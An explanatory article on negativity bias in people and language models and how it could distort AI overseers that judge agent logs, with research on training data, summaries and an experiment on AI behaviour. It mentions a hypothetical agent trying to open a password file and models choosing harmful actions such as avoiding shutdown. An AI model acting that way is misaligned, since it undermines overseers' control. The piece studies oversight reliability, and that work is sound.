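# Negativity bias in language models and its effects on AI oversight

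## What negativity bias means in people and in language models

Negativity bias is the tendency to give bad information more weight than good information of equal strength. Psychologists have studied it for decades, mostly in how people judge one another and react to losses. It now matters for artificial intelligence too, because developers use language models to monitor other AI systems, summarise incidents and write risk assessments. These models may have learned the same bias from the human text they were trained on.

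Suppose an overseer model, a language model that judges the behaviour of other AI systems, reads the log of a coding agent. One line shows the agent trying to open a password file outside its working folder. The surrounding lines are reassuring because they show that the system refused the request and that the agent noted the refusal, returned to its task and sent nothing over the network. The overseer must say whether there is a problem. "Yes" is a defensible answer, but the overseer might also give it for a poor reason, which is that one alarming line outweighs the others whatever they contain. Distinguishing a justified "yes" from a biased one is harder than it looks, and psychologists encountered most of the difficulties first.

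### Bad against good in people

Baumeister, Bratslavsky and colleagues (2001), in *Bad Is Stronger Than Good*, reviewed findings from across psychology and concluded that bad events affect people more than good events of the same type. This claim compares equal amounts of good and bad, so good events can still outweigh bad ones overall, because most lives contain more of them. In one of the diary studies they cite, a bad day lowered people's well-being the next day, while a good day had no noticeable effect on the next.

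Their example closest to oversight is a 1961 hiring study, in which Bolster and Springbett measured how much new information it took to reverse an interviewer's first judgement of a candidate. Interviewers who leaned towards hiring switched after 3.8 unfavourable items, while those who leaned towards rejection needed 8.8 favourable ones.

Baumeister and colleagues offer an evolutionary explanation for this asymmetry. Ignoring a danger even once may leave a person maimed or dead, while missing an opportunity may lead only to regret. On this view, people who lacked the asymmetry would have left fewer descendants.

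Rozin and Royzman independently reached a similar conclusion the same year in *Negativity Bias, Negativity Dominance, and Contagion*. They also split the bias into four elements, which later writers often fail to distinguish.

Negative potency means that a bad event has more subjective force than a good event of the same objective size. For example, losing $100 feels worse than winning $100 feels good. Similarly, a sitting American president's party loses votes in economic downturns but gains almost none in upturns. Potency is hard to demonstrate because researchers need a scale, usually money, on which the two events are equal. Even with money, Rozin and Royzman did not reliably find the effect for simple wins and losses in their own unpublished data.

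"Steeper negative gradients" means that as events get closer in space or time, the badness of bad ones grows faster than the appeal of good ones. The clearest evidence is a 1948 experiment in which Brown measured how hard rats pulled towards food, or away from the site of an electric shock, at different points along an alley. The pull away from the shock changed more sharply with distance. Similarly, people rated a pair of events, one good and one bad, more negatively when both were due the next day than when both were a month away.

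Negativity dominance means that a combination of good and bad events seems worse than the sum of its parts. Suppose that someone finds losing $100 exactly as bad as winning $150 is good. The larger win already makes up for potency, the tendency of a loss to weigh more than an equal gain. If the person still feels worse off after both events, that is negativity dominance. Contamination is a vivid example, since brief contact with a cockroach ruins a meal, but no food could make a plate of cockroaches appetising by touching it. Moral judgement shows a similar pattern. Rozin, Royzman and a colleague asked a few hundred psychology students how many lives a murderer would have to save, each at the risk of the murderer's own, to be forgiven for one killing. The median answer was 25.

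The last element is negative differentiation, which means that people have more elaborate ways of thinking and talking about bad things than about good ones. Rozin and Royzman listed 31 English words for kinds of pain and only 14 for kinds of pleasure. People also look harder for the causes of bad events.

Dominance matters most in the agent's log, because the overseer has to form one verdict from mixed evidence. Rozin and Royzman consider it the most robust of the four elements, citing work by Lupfer, Weeks and Dupuis that found no negativity bias when comparing wholly good characters with wholly bad ones. That finding may not hold generally. In a 1965 experiment that Baumeister and colleagues describe, Anderson found that people with only bad traits made a stronger impression than people with only good ones, even though the traits were equally far from neutral.

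Order may matter as well. *Dwelling on the bad* (Burns, Pothos and White, 2025) reanalysed three published studies and added two new experiments. A negative item shifted people's response to a later positive item more than a positive item shifted their response to a later negative one. If a model behaved like this, its verdict on the log would depend partly on whether the password line came near the top.

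### When good information wins

Psychologists have documented positive biases almost as thoroughly. One is the positivity offset, a tendency to see mild or neutral situations as slightly good. *The role of selective attention in the positivity offset* explains how it can coexist with negativity bias. People react more positively than negatively to pictures and words that are not arousing, but their negative reactions grow faster as arousal increases. *Expanding the positivity offset theory of anhedonia to the psychosis continuum* reports both effects in one study, with an estimated positive reaction of 5.29 and a negative one of 2.89 at zero arousal. An overseer with this pattern would approve dull logs too readily and overreact to vivid ones, and an average over all its verdicts could easily hide both errors.

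Another tendency is the Pollyanna principle, named after the cheerful heroine of a novel. People use positive words more often than negative ones, and over longer intervals they tend to remember pleasant things better. Matlin and Stang, who set out the principle in 1978, collected well over 100 findings on memory, most of which showed an advantage for positive material. Rozin and Royzman accept that memory favours the positive, but they suspect that people work to neutralise bad memories over time, which would itself be a sign of how strong those memories were. Baumeister and colleagues consider the same literature mixed.

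Claims about reading speed have held up less well. *The Role of Emotional Valence* lists experiments in which people recognised positive words faster than negative ones. A later meta-analysis, *How does emotional content influence visual word recognition?*, found strong signs that journals had favoured studies that found an effect. After correction for this bias, the difference shrank to a negligible 0.017 standard deviations.

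Skowronski and Carlston argued that people give the most weight to behavior that best distinguishes one kind of person from another, which isn't always bad behavior. Honest and dishonest people both tell the truth most of the time, so a lie is informative. Ability works the other way, because clever people sometimes do stupid things but stupid people rarely do brilliant ones. In their experiments, dishonest acts outweighed honest ones, and intelligent acts outweighed stupid ones. Someone who behaved brilliantly once and stupidly three times still came across as intelligent. This theory does not account for everything. Martijn and colleagues looked at overall impressions instead of single traits, and found that any bad trait, moral or intellectual, lowered the impression more than averaging would predict.

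Rarity may also partly explain negativity bias. In *(No) Valence Asymmetries in Evaluative Conditioning*, Sperlich and Unkelbach studied how people come to like or dislike a neutral thing after seeing it next to something pleasant or unpleasant. They reanalysed earlier data and found no negativity bias. They suspected this was because experimenters usually show equal numbers of good and bad images, whereas bad things are rarer in daily life, so they varied the numbers in a set of studies with 785 participants. Some people saw four shapes paired with positive images and one with a negative image, and others saw the reverse, according to *Negativity Bias*, an In-Mind article for general readers by Sperlich and Tabea Zorn. The rarer kind of image had the stronger effect, whether it was positive or negative.

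The philosopher Corns (2018) makes the most sweeping objection in *Rethinking the Negativity Bias*, arguing that the hypothesis is too loosely stated to test. Baumeister and colleagues let "strength" cover size, duration, consistency and much else, although an effect can be strong by one of these measures and weak by another. They even count both slower processing of bad information and faster decisions based on it as signs of its strength. With measures that loose, almost any difference can confirm the theory. Corns adds that many of the findings may be explained by how informative or surprising events are, rather than by how bad they are. For example, an insult from a partner perhaps hurts more than a hug pleases because people expect hugs.

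In a later interview with the British Psychological Society, *Life is mostly good, despite the greater power of bad things*, Baumeister still maintained that nobody had found a genuine case in which good is stronger than bad with all else equal. Sperlich and Unkelbach's work is not such a case either, since equal numbers produced a tie, but a tie still casts doubt on a general law that bad is stronger. It seems fair to conclude that bad information often does weigh more with people, especially in moral judgements and when good and bad are mixed, and that how rare and informative it is explains a good part of the effect. Neta (2026) describes a stable tendency in some people to read ambiguous events as bad and in others to read them as good, and argues that the initial response is negative in both groups.

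### How a model could come to have the bias

The evolutionary explanation does not apply to language models, because they did not evolve under threat from predators. If a model has a negativity bias, the bias came from its training, which happens in stages.

In pretraining, developers have a large network predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of mostly human writing, and they adjust it after each prediction to make the right continuation more likely. The resulting base model can continue a news story or a bug report in a fitting style, but it is an unreliable assistant because it may follow a question with more questions if such a page would plausibly continue that way. In post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant. They train it on examples of good answers, then have people or other models rate its own answers, and adjust it to produce more of what the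 raters prefer. A negative slant could enter at either stage. A model might learn to dwell on bad news from human text (even though written language on the whole leans positive), or raters might reward answers that sound cautious. Pretraining is the likelier source if the base model already shows the slant, and post-training is likelier if only the finished assistant does.

### Four different things under one name

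Corns's complaint about "strength" applies at least as much to models. Researchers and users say a model has a negativity bias when they have seen any of four rather different things, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the others.

A model may keep more negative than positive content when it shortens a text. For example, it might summarize the agent's log in one sentence that mentions the attempt on the password file but leaves out the refusal. Researchers can measure this bias by adding good and bad items of similar importance to a text and counting how many of each appear in the summary. The omission doesn't show how serious the model considers the attempt, since the same model might rate its severity as 2 on a scale from 0 to 10.

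A model may instead rate bad outcomes more intensely than comparable good ones. On a scale from −10 to 10, for example, it might give −8 to an agent that destroys a day's work and 5 to an agent that recovers a day's work everyone had given up for lost. This would be potency in Rozin and Royzman's sense. A model that rates like this could still write a balanced summary that includes both the refusal and the quiet network.

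A tendency to answer "no" is different again, and it is the easiest to mistake for gloom. A model with this tendency answers "no" to both "Is this log free of problems?" and "Does this log show a problem?" when asked about the same log. The answers contradict each other, so they reveal a preference for the word "no" and tell us very little about how the model weighs evidence. Anyone who asked only the first question would report a negativity bias, while the second question alone would suggest the opposite. Asking both questions is an easy way to detect the problem.

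Finally, a network may process bad news differently inside, for instance with stronger activity or in different layers, the successive steps through which it transforms a text. This difference need not show in its answers, because later layers could even it out and leave the model's summaries and ratings balanced. A model that processes good and bad news alike might also write a mostly negative summary because it was instructed to "list the main concerns".

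Research on the human brain suggests caution in interpreting a language model's internal activity. *Negative information weighs more heavily on the brain* reports a larger electrical response to negative pictures than to positive ones that were equally frequent, extreme and arousing. According to *Neural Correlates of Processing Negative and Sexually Arousing Pictures*, other laboratories found no difference, or a larger response to positive pictures, and some researchers came to suspect that the choice of pictures had produced the original effect. Comparing a model's activity on sentences about good and bad news carries the same risk, because the sentences also differ in length, vocabulary and how surprising they are.

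### Why caution is not always bias

None of this shows that an overseer should weigh good and bad equally. An overseer can raise a false alarm by flagging a harmless case, or commit a miss by letting a real problem pass. The balance between these errors depends on its threshold, the level of suspicion above which it flags a case. Lowering the threshold catches more real problems but also causes more false alarms.

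Suppose two overseers each review the same 1,000 logs, 10 of which contain a real problem. The jumpy one flags 60 logs, catching all 10 problems and raising 50 false alarms. The calmer one flags 12, catching 7 problems and raising 5 false alarms. The calmer overseer makes 8 mistakes, including its 3 misses, while the jumpy one makes 50. But if a person needs ten minutes to dismiss each false alarm, the calmer overseer saves only seven and a half hours in exchange for the three problems it misses. Anyone willing to spend more than two and a half hours to catch one such problem should therefore prefer the jumpy overseer, and most organisations presumably would be willing if the problem were stolen passwords.

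Baumeister and colleagues note that hiring a bad employee may do more harm than turning away a good one. If so, the interviewers in the hiring study may have been acting sensibly when they needed only 3.8 unfavorable items to turn against a candidate but 8.8 favorable ones to change their minds the other way. We can't tell from these numbers alone, because nobody recorded how much harm each kind of mistake would have done.

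Calling an overseer biased therefore requires a stated standard, and there are two obvious ones. The simpler is accuracy. If an overseer gives each of 100 logs a 40% chance of containing a real problem, about 40 of them should contain one. If only 5 do, the overseer is overestimating the risk, however harmful a miss would be. The other standard is whether the threshold for flagging a log, given accurate probabilities, fits the harm that misses and false alarms do. In oversight, negativity bias is the extra weight on bad information that neither standard justifies.

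Adding up good and bad lines would be a poor standard for either purpose. If the log showed that the agent had copied the passwords to an outside server, a thousand lines of ordinary work would not make up for it, and an overseer would be right to give them almost no weight. The refusal of the agent's request should count, however, because it bears directly on how much harm was done. One way to check whether the overseer took it into account is to edit that line so that the system grants the request, then run the overseer again. If its estimate of the harm stays the same, it failed to account for the refusal.

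The two standards also need to stay separate in practice. If a model inflates its probabilities because misses are harmful, and a person then sets a low threshold for the same reason, the harm of a miss is counted twice. Each step may look prudent on its own, but reviewers get far more false alarms than the relative harms of misses and false alarms can justify.

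## How training could pass the bias on

The most obvious explanation for a biased overseer is that it learned the bias from its pretraining data. People notice bad news more than good, so they write more about it. The model learns to predict what they write, and its judgements then lean the same way. Cody Buntain of the University of Maryland makes an argument of this kind in *How Images Reflect AI’s Dark ‘Spiral’*, an article from TRAILS, a research institute on trustworthy AI. Buntain and a high-school student, Maneet Mehta, studied 14 million pictures from the image generator Stable Diffusion. Even when prompts leaned towards joy or excitement, the pictures tended to evoke fear. Buntain blames training data from social media, where frightening posts get more reactions, and expects the new pictures to be used in the next round of training.

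A gap between prompts and pictures doesn't show what caused it, and generating pictures is very different from judging logs. For language models, the argument depends on four assumptions. Readers' interest in bad news has to change what people write, and the resulting negative slant has to remain in the text that developers collect. The model then has to learn the slant as a general expectation rather than as a feature of certain kinds of writing. That expectation also has to affect how the model judges text, not just how it continues it.

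### From clicks to text

There is good evidence that negative words in headlines attract readers. In *Negativity drives online news consumption*, Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023) analysed experiments by Upworthy, a website known for clickbait. The site randomly showed visitors different headlines for the same story. The analysis covered 12,448 of these trials, with 53,699 headlines shown more than 205 million times in total. In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%, and each additional positive word lowered it by 1.0%.

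All the headlines in a trial led to the same story, so the difference must come from the wording and not the event. The difference is small, though, since one more negative word would raise the average click rate from 1.39% to about 1.42%. Other features of a headline can matter much more. Two headlines for a story about a girl and some cartoons had click rates of 1.10% and 0.66%, although each contained a negative word ("crushed" in one, "troubling" in the other).

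A click also adds no text to a training corpus, though sharing an article comes closer to doing so. *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* reports the finding in its title and notes that such sharing would give journalists a reason to write more negatively. But competing for clicks had not made Upworthy's headlines mostly negative. Robertson and colleagues classed 2.83% of the words as positive and 2.62% as negative.

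Social media may also contribute less to language models than Buntain's argument suggests. Most developers start from Common Crawl, a public collection of over 300 billion web pages. According to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), Common Crawl leaves out pages that require a login, including much of social media. Blogs, Wikipedia and eBay are among its most frequent sources. The missing social media weakens the second assumption but doesn't refute it, because developers can add other collections.

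### Positive words, negative events

Dodds, Clark and colleagues (2014), in *Human language reveals a universal positivity bias*, made the broadest measurement of how positive or negative human language is. They took the 5,000 most common words from each of 24 collections of text in 10 languages, including books, news, tweets, film subtitles and song lyrics. Native speakers rated how each word made them feel, from 1 (saddest) to 9 (happiest), with 50 ratings per word. In all 24 collections, the median word scored above the neutral 5. Rarer words leaned positive about as much as common ones, so a few very common positive words can't explain the result.

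The raters saw single words without any context, which weakens this apparent objection to the inheritance argument. Dodds and colleagues say that particular texts may still lean negative. Suppose 10,000 flights land safely at an airport in a month and one skids off the runway. The local paper runs a single story, about the accident. That story may well contain more positive words than negative ones, because it describes the brave crew, the successful evacuation and the passengers who are now safe at home. A word count would rate it as positive, but someone who knew the airport only from the paper would think that every flight there ends badly.

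Reviews show that this can happen even when the writer is complaining. Aithal and Tan (2021), in *On Positivity Bias in Negative Reviews*, found more positive than negative words in negative reviews of restaurants, films, hotels, products and scientific papers. Only 11.3% of the positive words were negated, as in "not clean", but a sentiment classifier rated 65.2% of the sentences containing positive words as negative. The classifier was trained on full reviews, so its ratings of single sentences are less accurate, but the results still show that a review can use mostly positive words to express a negative opinion.

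Negative words may also carry more information than positive ones. Garcia, Garas and Schweitzer (2011) found this pattern in English, German and Spanish in *Positive words carry less information than negative words*. A related effect is what linguists call reporting bias, the tendency to write about unusual things and leave ordinary ones unsaid. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) describes it as a long-standing obstacle to learning from text how often things happen. Reporting bias favours rare events whether they are good or bad, so if bad events are rarer in daily life, as Sperlich and Unkelbach suggested, text would overrepresent them.

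The measurement that the argument needs is a count of good and bad events of similar importance in a pretraining corpus. The published measurements come at it from the side:

- *The Pile* (2021), which introduced a widely used 800-gigabyte corpus, measured the sentiment of words that occur near terms for gender, religion and race. It found no significant difference in sentiment between men and women.
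- Johnson, Ash and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data*, scored about 13 million passages from Dolma, a corpus of 3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Their scales include how central emotion and conflict are to a passage, but joy and grief would both count as emotion.
- *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) did score sentences as positive or negative, and found the small BabyLM corpus more negative than the one behind BERT, an early language model. This ranks two corpora without saying whether either exaggerates bad events.

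Developers also filter the training data they collect. *Do Large Language Models Mirror Cognitive Language Processing?* (2024) found that models' internal activity resembled human brain activity more closely for positive text than for negative text. The paper suggests that removing toxic pages may have left the training data more positive, though it did not test this.

So the second assumption remains open. A model that inherited the balance of words would lean positive, while one that inherited the choice of events might lean negative. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) offer the balance of words as one explanation for why a base model rated gains more strongly than equal losses.

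### Predicting a slant without adopting it

A model trained on a heavily slanted corpus would not necessarily become biased itself, because it predicts text better if it takes account of where the text comes from. If a newspaper story begins with a plane approaching a runway, an accident is quite likely to follow, since the paper probably wouldn't have printed the story otherwise. An accident is very unlikely to follow a line in an airport's landing register. A model that treated these openings alike would predict both badly, so training pushes it to learn the newspaper's slant as a fact about newspapers.

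*Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) found that the phrase "as an AI language model" never occurs in the 383 billion tokens of the Pile, a pretraining dataset, but occurs thousands of times per billion tokens in two sets of post-training data. Pretraining text does contain people's reports of what a chatbot said, so a base model can learn how people describe machines, including sinister ones, without taking any of those descriptions as its own point of view.

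There is evidence that models can partly overcome reporting bias. Writers seldom mention that a banana is yellow, so a model that only counted which words occur together would get the colours of common things wrong. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, asked models for the typical colours of objects. Earlier work had found that small models exaggerate the bias in their training text, but the very large models overcame some of it. Colour is an easy case, however, and *Event knowledge in large language models* suggests that overreporting of unlikely events may be one reason models have trouble telling them from likely ones.

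A coin-toss experiment in *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (Nguyen, 2026) gives more direct evidence on whether base models expect the worse outcome. In each of 400 prompts, a user tosses a coin to choose between a harmless request and a harmful one, and the text stops just before the user reports the result. Nguyen compared the model's probabilities for "heads" and "tails", balancing the prompts so that a preference for "heads" or for the first task would cancel out. Base models from three families treated the coin as roughly fair, with one mild exception. If they had learned from their training text that things generally turn out badly, they should have leaned towards the harmful request. But the odds of a coin toss are well known, and a model might behave differently when it has to estimate the odds itself.

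An overseer could still pick up the slant from the kind of document that its task resembles. People mostly post logs when they need help with a fault or are writing up an incident, so logs on the web presumably contain problems far more often than a company's routine logs do. A model could learn the web's rate accurately and then overestimate the risk in routine logs. It would fail the test of accuracy because it assumed the wrong base rate, not because it gave bad lines too much weight. Telling the model how often routine logs contain a problem should help with a wrong base rate, but would help much less if the model overreacts to alarming lines.

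### Experiments that change the documents

The best way to learn how a kind of text affects a model is to train otherwise similar models on different amounts of it. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this with writing about AI in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on about 550 billion tokens. One got ordinary web text, and another got web text with most writing about AI removed. The other two got ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, which showed AI systems behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

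They then gave each base model thousands of short scenarios in which an AI assistant must choose between an acceptable action and a harmful but tempting one, such as avoiding shutdown. Some scenarios covered the same situations as the synthetic documents, while others came from textbooks and had no matching documents.

| Training text | Harmful choices, matching scenarios | Harmful choices, textbook scenarios |
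|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad AI behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Good AI behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

The way documents portray AI clearly can change what a model does. But the added stories of bad behaviour had only a modest effect, and none on the textbook scenarios, while the effect of the good examples carried over almost fully. This does not fit well with the idea that models learn more readily from bad material than from good. One reason may be that the good documents often described an AI considering the harmful action and explained why it chose otherwise, so they taught a way of making decisions as well as a favourable picture of AI.

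The experiment also did not measure negativity bias, because Tice and colleagues asked what an AI assistant would do rather than how serious another system's behaviour was. A model trained on many stories about scheming machines might be too suspicious of the agents it monitors, and giving these four models some logs to assess would be an easy way to test this. Pretraining was also too expensive for the team to repeat each run, so chance could account for some of the smaller differences.

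Post-training may shrink or even reverse a slant in the base model. All four models went through the same post-training. With a system prompt telling them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with good examples made harmful choices 9% of the time and the ordinary one 34%, so pretraining still mattered. But the model with extra bad examples now did better than the ordinary one. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) reports something similar for toxic language. Adding toxic text to the pretraining data made the untreated model more toxic, but it also made later attempts to remove the toxicity more effective.

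### Post-training as a rival source

Post-training could also create a new slant. Raters who reward cautious answers could make a model warier, and so could safety examples, which are common. In the post-training that Tice and colleagues used, which closely follows a public recipe, safety examples make up about 7% of the example conversations and 10% of the pairs of better and worse answers. A model that learns from these examples to spot harmful requests could become quicker to see harm elsewhere.

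Training could equally bias models towards the positive. In Nguyen's coin test, most post-trained models favoured the harmless request, some of them heavily, with one version of Qwen 2.5 giving it about 83% of the probability. Nguyen traced the change in OLMo 3.1, a model whose developers publish its intermediate stages. The preference appeared when they began training the model on pairs of better and worse chat answers. It did not appear in a sister model trained on pairs that ranked reasoning instead, so the qualities preferred in the pairs seem to matter more than the training method.

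Chat models' prose can also sound more positive than people's. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) scored sentences from −1 for very negative to +1 for very positive. People's sentences averaged 0.135, Gemma's 0.146, Llama's 0.160 and GPT-4o's 0.260. The comparison included no base models, so some of the difference may come from pretraining. Raters who prefer a measured tone could also lead models to tone down both good and bad news, which would show most clearly in summaries.

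The direction of training's effect depends on the developer. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) studied expressions of distress, such as despair over an unsolvable puzzle. To include base models, they gave every model the beginning of the same answer and scored how it continued. Base models from the Gemma, Qwen and OLMo families expressed similar amounts of distress. Post-training raised the amount in Gemma and lowered it in the other two. From a neutral beginning, 6% of the post-trained Gemma's continuations became highly distressed, compared with 2% for its base model and none for the post-trained Qwen and OLMo. Expressing distress is different from overweighting bad evidence, but the result makes it risky to generalise from one developer's models.

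Research on other biases suggests that pretraining plays a larger role. *Instructed to Bias* (2023) found cognitive biases in post-trained models but did not settle where they came from. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) trained two base models separately on each of two sets of instruction data. Across 32 biases, including loss aversion, models with the same base resembled each other more than models trained on the same instructions did. The grouping by base was fairly loose, scoring 0.104 on a scale where 1 means perfectly separate groups, but grouping by instructions scored only 0.028.

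Pretraining and post-training often both contribute to a bias. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) found that pretraining and the first stage of post-training together accounted for a large share of the biases it measured in an OLMo model, and that later stages kept adding more. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) found that the parts of a model that make it agree with a user's stated opinion were already present in the base model, and that post-training more than doubled the effect of the strongest one. By contrast, *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) found no systematic change in how OLMo 3 models handled risky choices during the later stages of post-training. It is therefore not safe to assume that either stage is the source of negativity bias.

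### A test that would separate the sources

Comparing a base model with its post-trained version on the same pairs of logs would give a better answer. The logs in each pair should differ only in whether something good or something bad happened. For example, an agent's change might make a nightly job three hours slower in one log and three hours faster in the other. Researchers should match the logs by quantities like these instead of asking people how serious each event feels, because people who overweight bad events would build their own bias into the test. Researchers should also state in the prompt that both kinds of change are equally common, so that rarity can't explain a difference.

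Researchers should give both models the log as a plain document that ends just before the answer, because a base model hasn't been trained to follow a chat format. They can then measure the probabilities of "yes" and "no", as Nguyen did with heads and tails. They should also ask each question in reverse. Suppose a model is 65% likely to answer "yes" to "Does this log show a major setback?" and 75% likely to answer "no" to "Is this log free of major setbacks?" Both answers indicate a setback, and their average probability is 70%. Suppose the corresponding figures for a major improvement in the matching good log are 45% and 55%, which average 50%. The model is then 20 points more likely to recognise the setback than the equal improvement, which indicates negativity bias. The 10-point gap between the two wordings is a separate preference for "no", which fine-tuning may have produced.

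| Base model | Post-trained version | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Bad weighs more | Bad weighs more, about equally | Pretraining created the bias and post-training left it alone |
| Bad weighs more | Bad weighs much more | Pretraining created the bias and post-training amplified it |
| Good and bad weigh the same | Bad weighs more | Post-training created the bias |
| Bad weighs more | Good and bad weigh the same | Post-training removed the bias or hid it |
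| Good weighs more | Bad weighs more | Post-training added enough caution to outweigh a cheerful base model |
| Good and bad weigh the same | Good and bad weigh the same | Neither stage created a bias, though the model may still prefer "no" |

Two more tests would make these explanations more secure. Running the post-trained model in its usual chat format as well would help show whether training removed the bias or only hid it. If the model weighs good and bad equally in chat but not in the plain document, the bias is still there. Presenting the same log as a newspaper story, a routine record and an incident report would show whether the bias comes from the model or from the kind of document. If the model gives more weight to the bad only in the newspaper version, it has probably just learned that newspapers emphasize bad news.

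The test should also cover models from several developers, because post-training affected Gemma and Qwen so differently. Even then, comparing two stages shows when the bias appeared but not which data caused it. To identify the data, researchers could swap post-training data between base models, as Itzhak and colleagues did, or pretrain small models on text with different proportions of good and bad events.

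## What model-written summaries keep and what they drop

Negativity bias is easiest to look for in summaries, because anyone can compare them with the originals. The best-known experiment found that ChatGPT kept more bad news than good. A far larger study from 2026 found that AI summaries of news sound less negative than the original articles. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the experiment mainly counted which details the summaries kept, while the later study measured their tone.

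### Bad news in ChatGPT's retellings

Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023), in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, used a method from psychology called a transmission chain. One person retells a story, the next person retells that version, and researchers track which details survive. Acerbi and Stubbersfield replaced the people with the version of ChatGPT that was public on 9 January 2023. They asked it to shorten a story, told it that it could leave things out, and then repeated the prompt twice, each time with its latest summary. They ran five of these three-step chains in each experiment.

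The stories came from earlier studies of people. In one, a girl flies to Australia. Some good things happen to her, such as a move to business class, and some bad ones, such as sitting close to a man with a nasty cold. Other details are ambiguous. For instance, she sees a man take an old woman's bag, and he may be stealing it or helping. ChatGPT kept more of the bad details than the good ones and mostly turned the ambiguous ones into bad ones, as people had done in the earlier studies.

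Another experiment used consumer reports. Each described a product, such as a running shoe, and included statements to pass on to a friend who was thinking of buying it. The statements about the shoe included a threat (the strap could cause sprained ankles), a negative but harmless detail (the fabric might smell), and a neutral detail (how the company fits the shoe to the runner).

| What ChatGPT favoured | Compared with | Coefficient |
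|---|---|---|
| Negative details | Positive details | 0.117 |
| Negative readings of ambiguous details | Positive readings, or leaving the detail ambiguous | 0.183 |
| Threats | Other negative statements and neutral ones | 0.523 |
| Negative statements without a threat | Neutral statements | 0.070 |

The coefficients are differences in proportions, averaged over the steps of a chain, so 0.117 means that ChatGPT kept about 12 percentage points more of the negative details than of the positive ones.

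The figure for threats is by far the largest, but it is weak evidence of negativity bias because the consumer reports contained no good news to compare with the threats. A warning about sprained ankles is also more useful to a friend about to buy running shoes than a description of the fitting process, so a sensible summariser would keep it. Only the 0.117 figure compares bad details directly with good ones.

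That comparison rests on a single story. The result is highly significant statistically, but all five chains started from the same text and prompt, so the statistics mostly show that ChatGPT would do much the same with this story again, not that it would do so with others. The bad details may have mattered more to the plot or appeared in more prominent places. People also kept more of the bad details in this story, as they would if those details were simply more important.

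Most of the change came in the first summary of each chain, and the later two largely repeated it. The evidence is therefore thinner than fifteen summaries would suggest, but the finding is more relevant to ordinary use, because a single request for a summary was enough to produce the effect. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) found that the effect of longer chains on a text depends on the task, the model and its fine-tuning.

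The way summaries treat ambiguous details may be the most worrying part for oversight. When a summary leaves out a reassuring fact, the remaining facts are still true. But if a log records that an agent "opened a connection to an outside server" and the summary describes the agent as "sending data out", the model has accused the agent of something the log doesn't establish. Someone who reads only the summary can't tell that the log was ambiguous.

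Acerbi and Stubbersfield made the inheritance argument too, attributing the bias to ChatGPT's training text. They warned that their results might not hold for other models, but thought it plausible that the biases would persist, because developers were unlikely to consider most of them harmful and remove them.

### What three browsers did to the news

Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, audited the summary buttons built into Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity Comet. They had each browser summarise 13,777 political articles from 15 American news outlets, which produced 41,331 summaries. A classifier trained on news posts then labelled the language of each article and summary as negative or not, and a language model rated anger and fear in each as absent, moderate or strong.

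All three measures fell. The table gives averages over the browsers, with approximate numbers of summaries per browser worked out from the percentages.

| | Articles that had it | Summary had less | Articles without it | Summary introduced it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negativity | 6,759 | 34.8% (about 2,350) | 7,018 | 8.8% (about 620) |
| Anger | 8,198 | 56.1% (about 4,600) | 5,579 | 2.3% (about 130) |
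| Fear | 10,693 | 21.2% (about 2,270) | 3,084 | 11.7% (about 360) |

The percentages in a row can't be subtracted from each other, because they are shares of different groups. For fear, 21.2% is less than twice 11.7%, but most of the articles expressed some fear, so about six summaries became less fearful for each one that introduced fear. Comparing all the articles with all the summaries is a safer way to see the overall change. The classifier found negative language in 49.1% of the articles and in 35% to 38% of the summaries, depending on the browser.

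The summaries did sound less negative, but this may not reflect how the models treat bad news, because summarising tends to make any extreme text more moderate. Shortening removes adjectives, jokes and outbursts of every kind. An article labelled "negative" can only keep that label or lose it, and some articles get the label by mistake and lose it when labelled again. A summariser that flattened joy and outrage equally would also have turned many negative articles neutral. To find out whether bad news gets special treatment, we would need to know how often positive articles lost their label too.

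Xia and colleagues don't make that comparison. Their classifier has only two labels, negative and not negative, so a delighted article and a dry one count as the same thing. The nearest substitute is their measure of how favourable each text was to the main American parties:

| Articles | Number | Summary was more neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable to Republicans | 835 | 41.2% |
| Critical of Republicans | 4,203 | 22.6% |
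| Favourable to Democrats | 752 | 34.9% |
| Critical of Democrats | 2,136 | 33.3% |

The summaries dropped praise for Republicans nearly twice as often as criticism of them, and dropped praise for Democrats about as often as criticism. After reading 20 of the articles and their 60 summaries, Xia and colleagues suggested that praise tended to lie in the framing, such as a warm description or a one-sided choice of quotations, which a summary easily loses. Criticism tended to be the substance of the article, so a summary that left it out would have had little content. This could explain more simply why the pattern resembles a mild negativity bias, even though the study found less negativity.

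There are also two statistical reasons to doubt the table's comparison. It follows only the articles that took a side, so it misses summaries that took a side when their article had not. It also compares a rare label with a common one, and a larger share of rare labels are mistakes or borderline cases, which often disappear when the software labels a second text. Comparing the total number of each label on the articles and on the summaries avoids both problems. On average across the browsers, the summaries had 21% fewer critical labels than the articles and 20% fewer favourable ones.

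Despite that near-tie, the results differed by party. Labels that helped Republicans, by praising them or criticising Democrats, fell by about 27%. Criticism of Republicans fell by 18% and praise for Democrats by 13%. Party therefore seems to explain more of the pattern than whether a text was positive or negative. Edge contributed a good deal to this because it neutralised pro-Republican articles far more often than the other browsers did.

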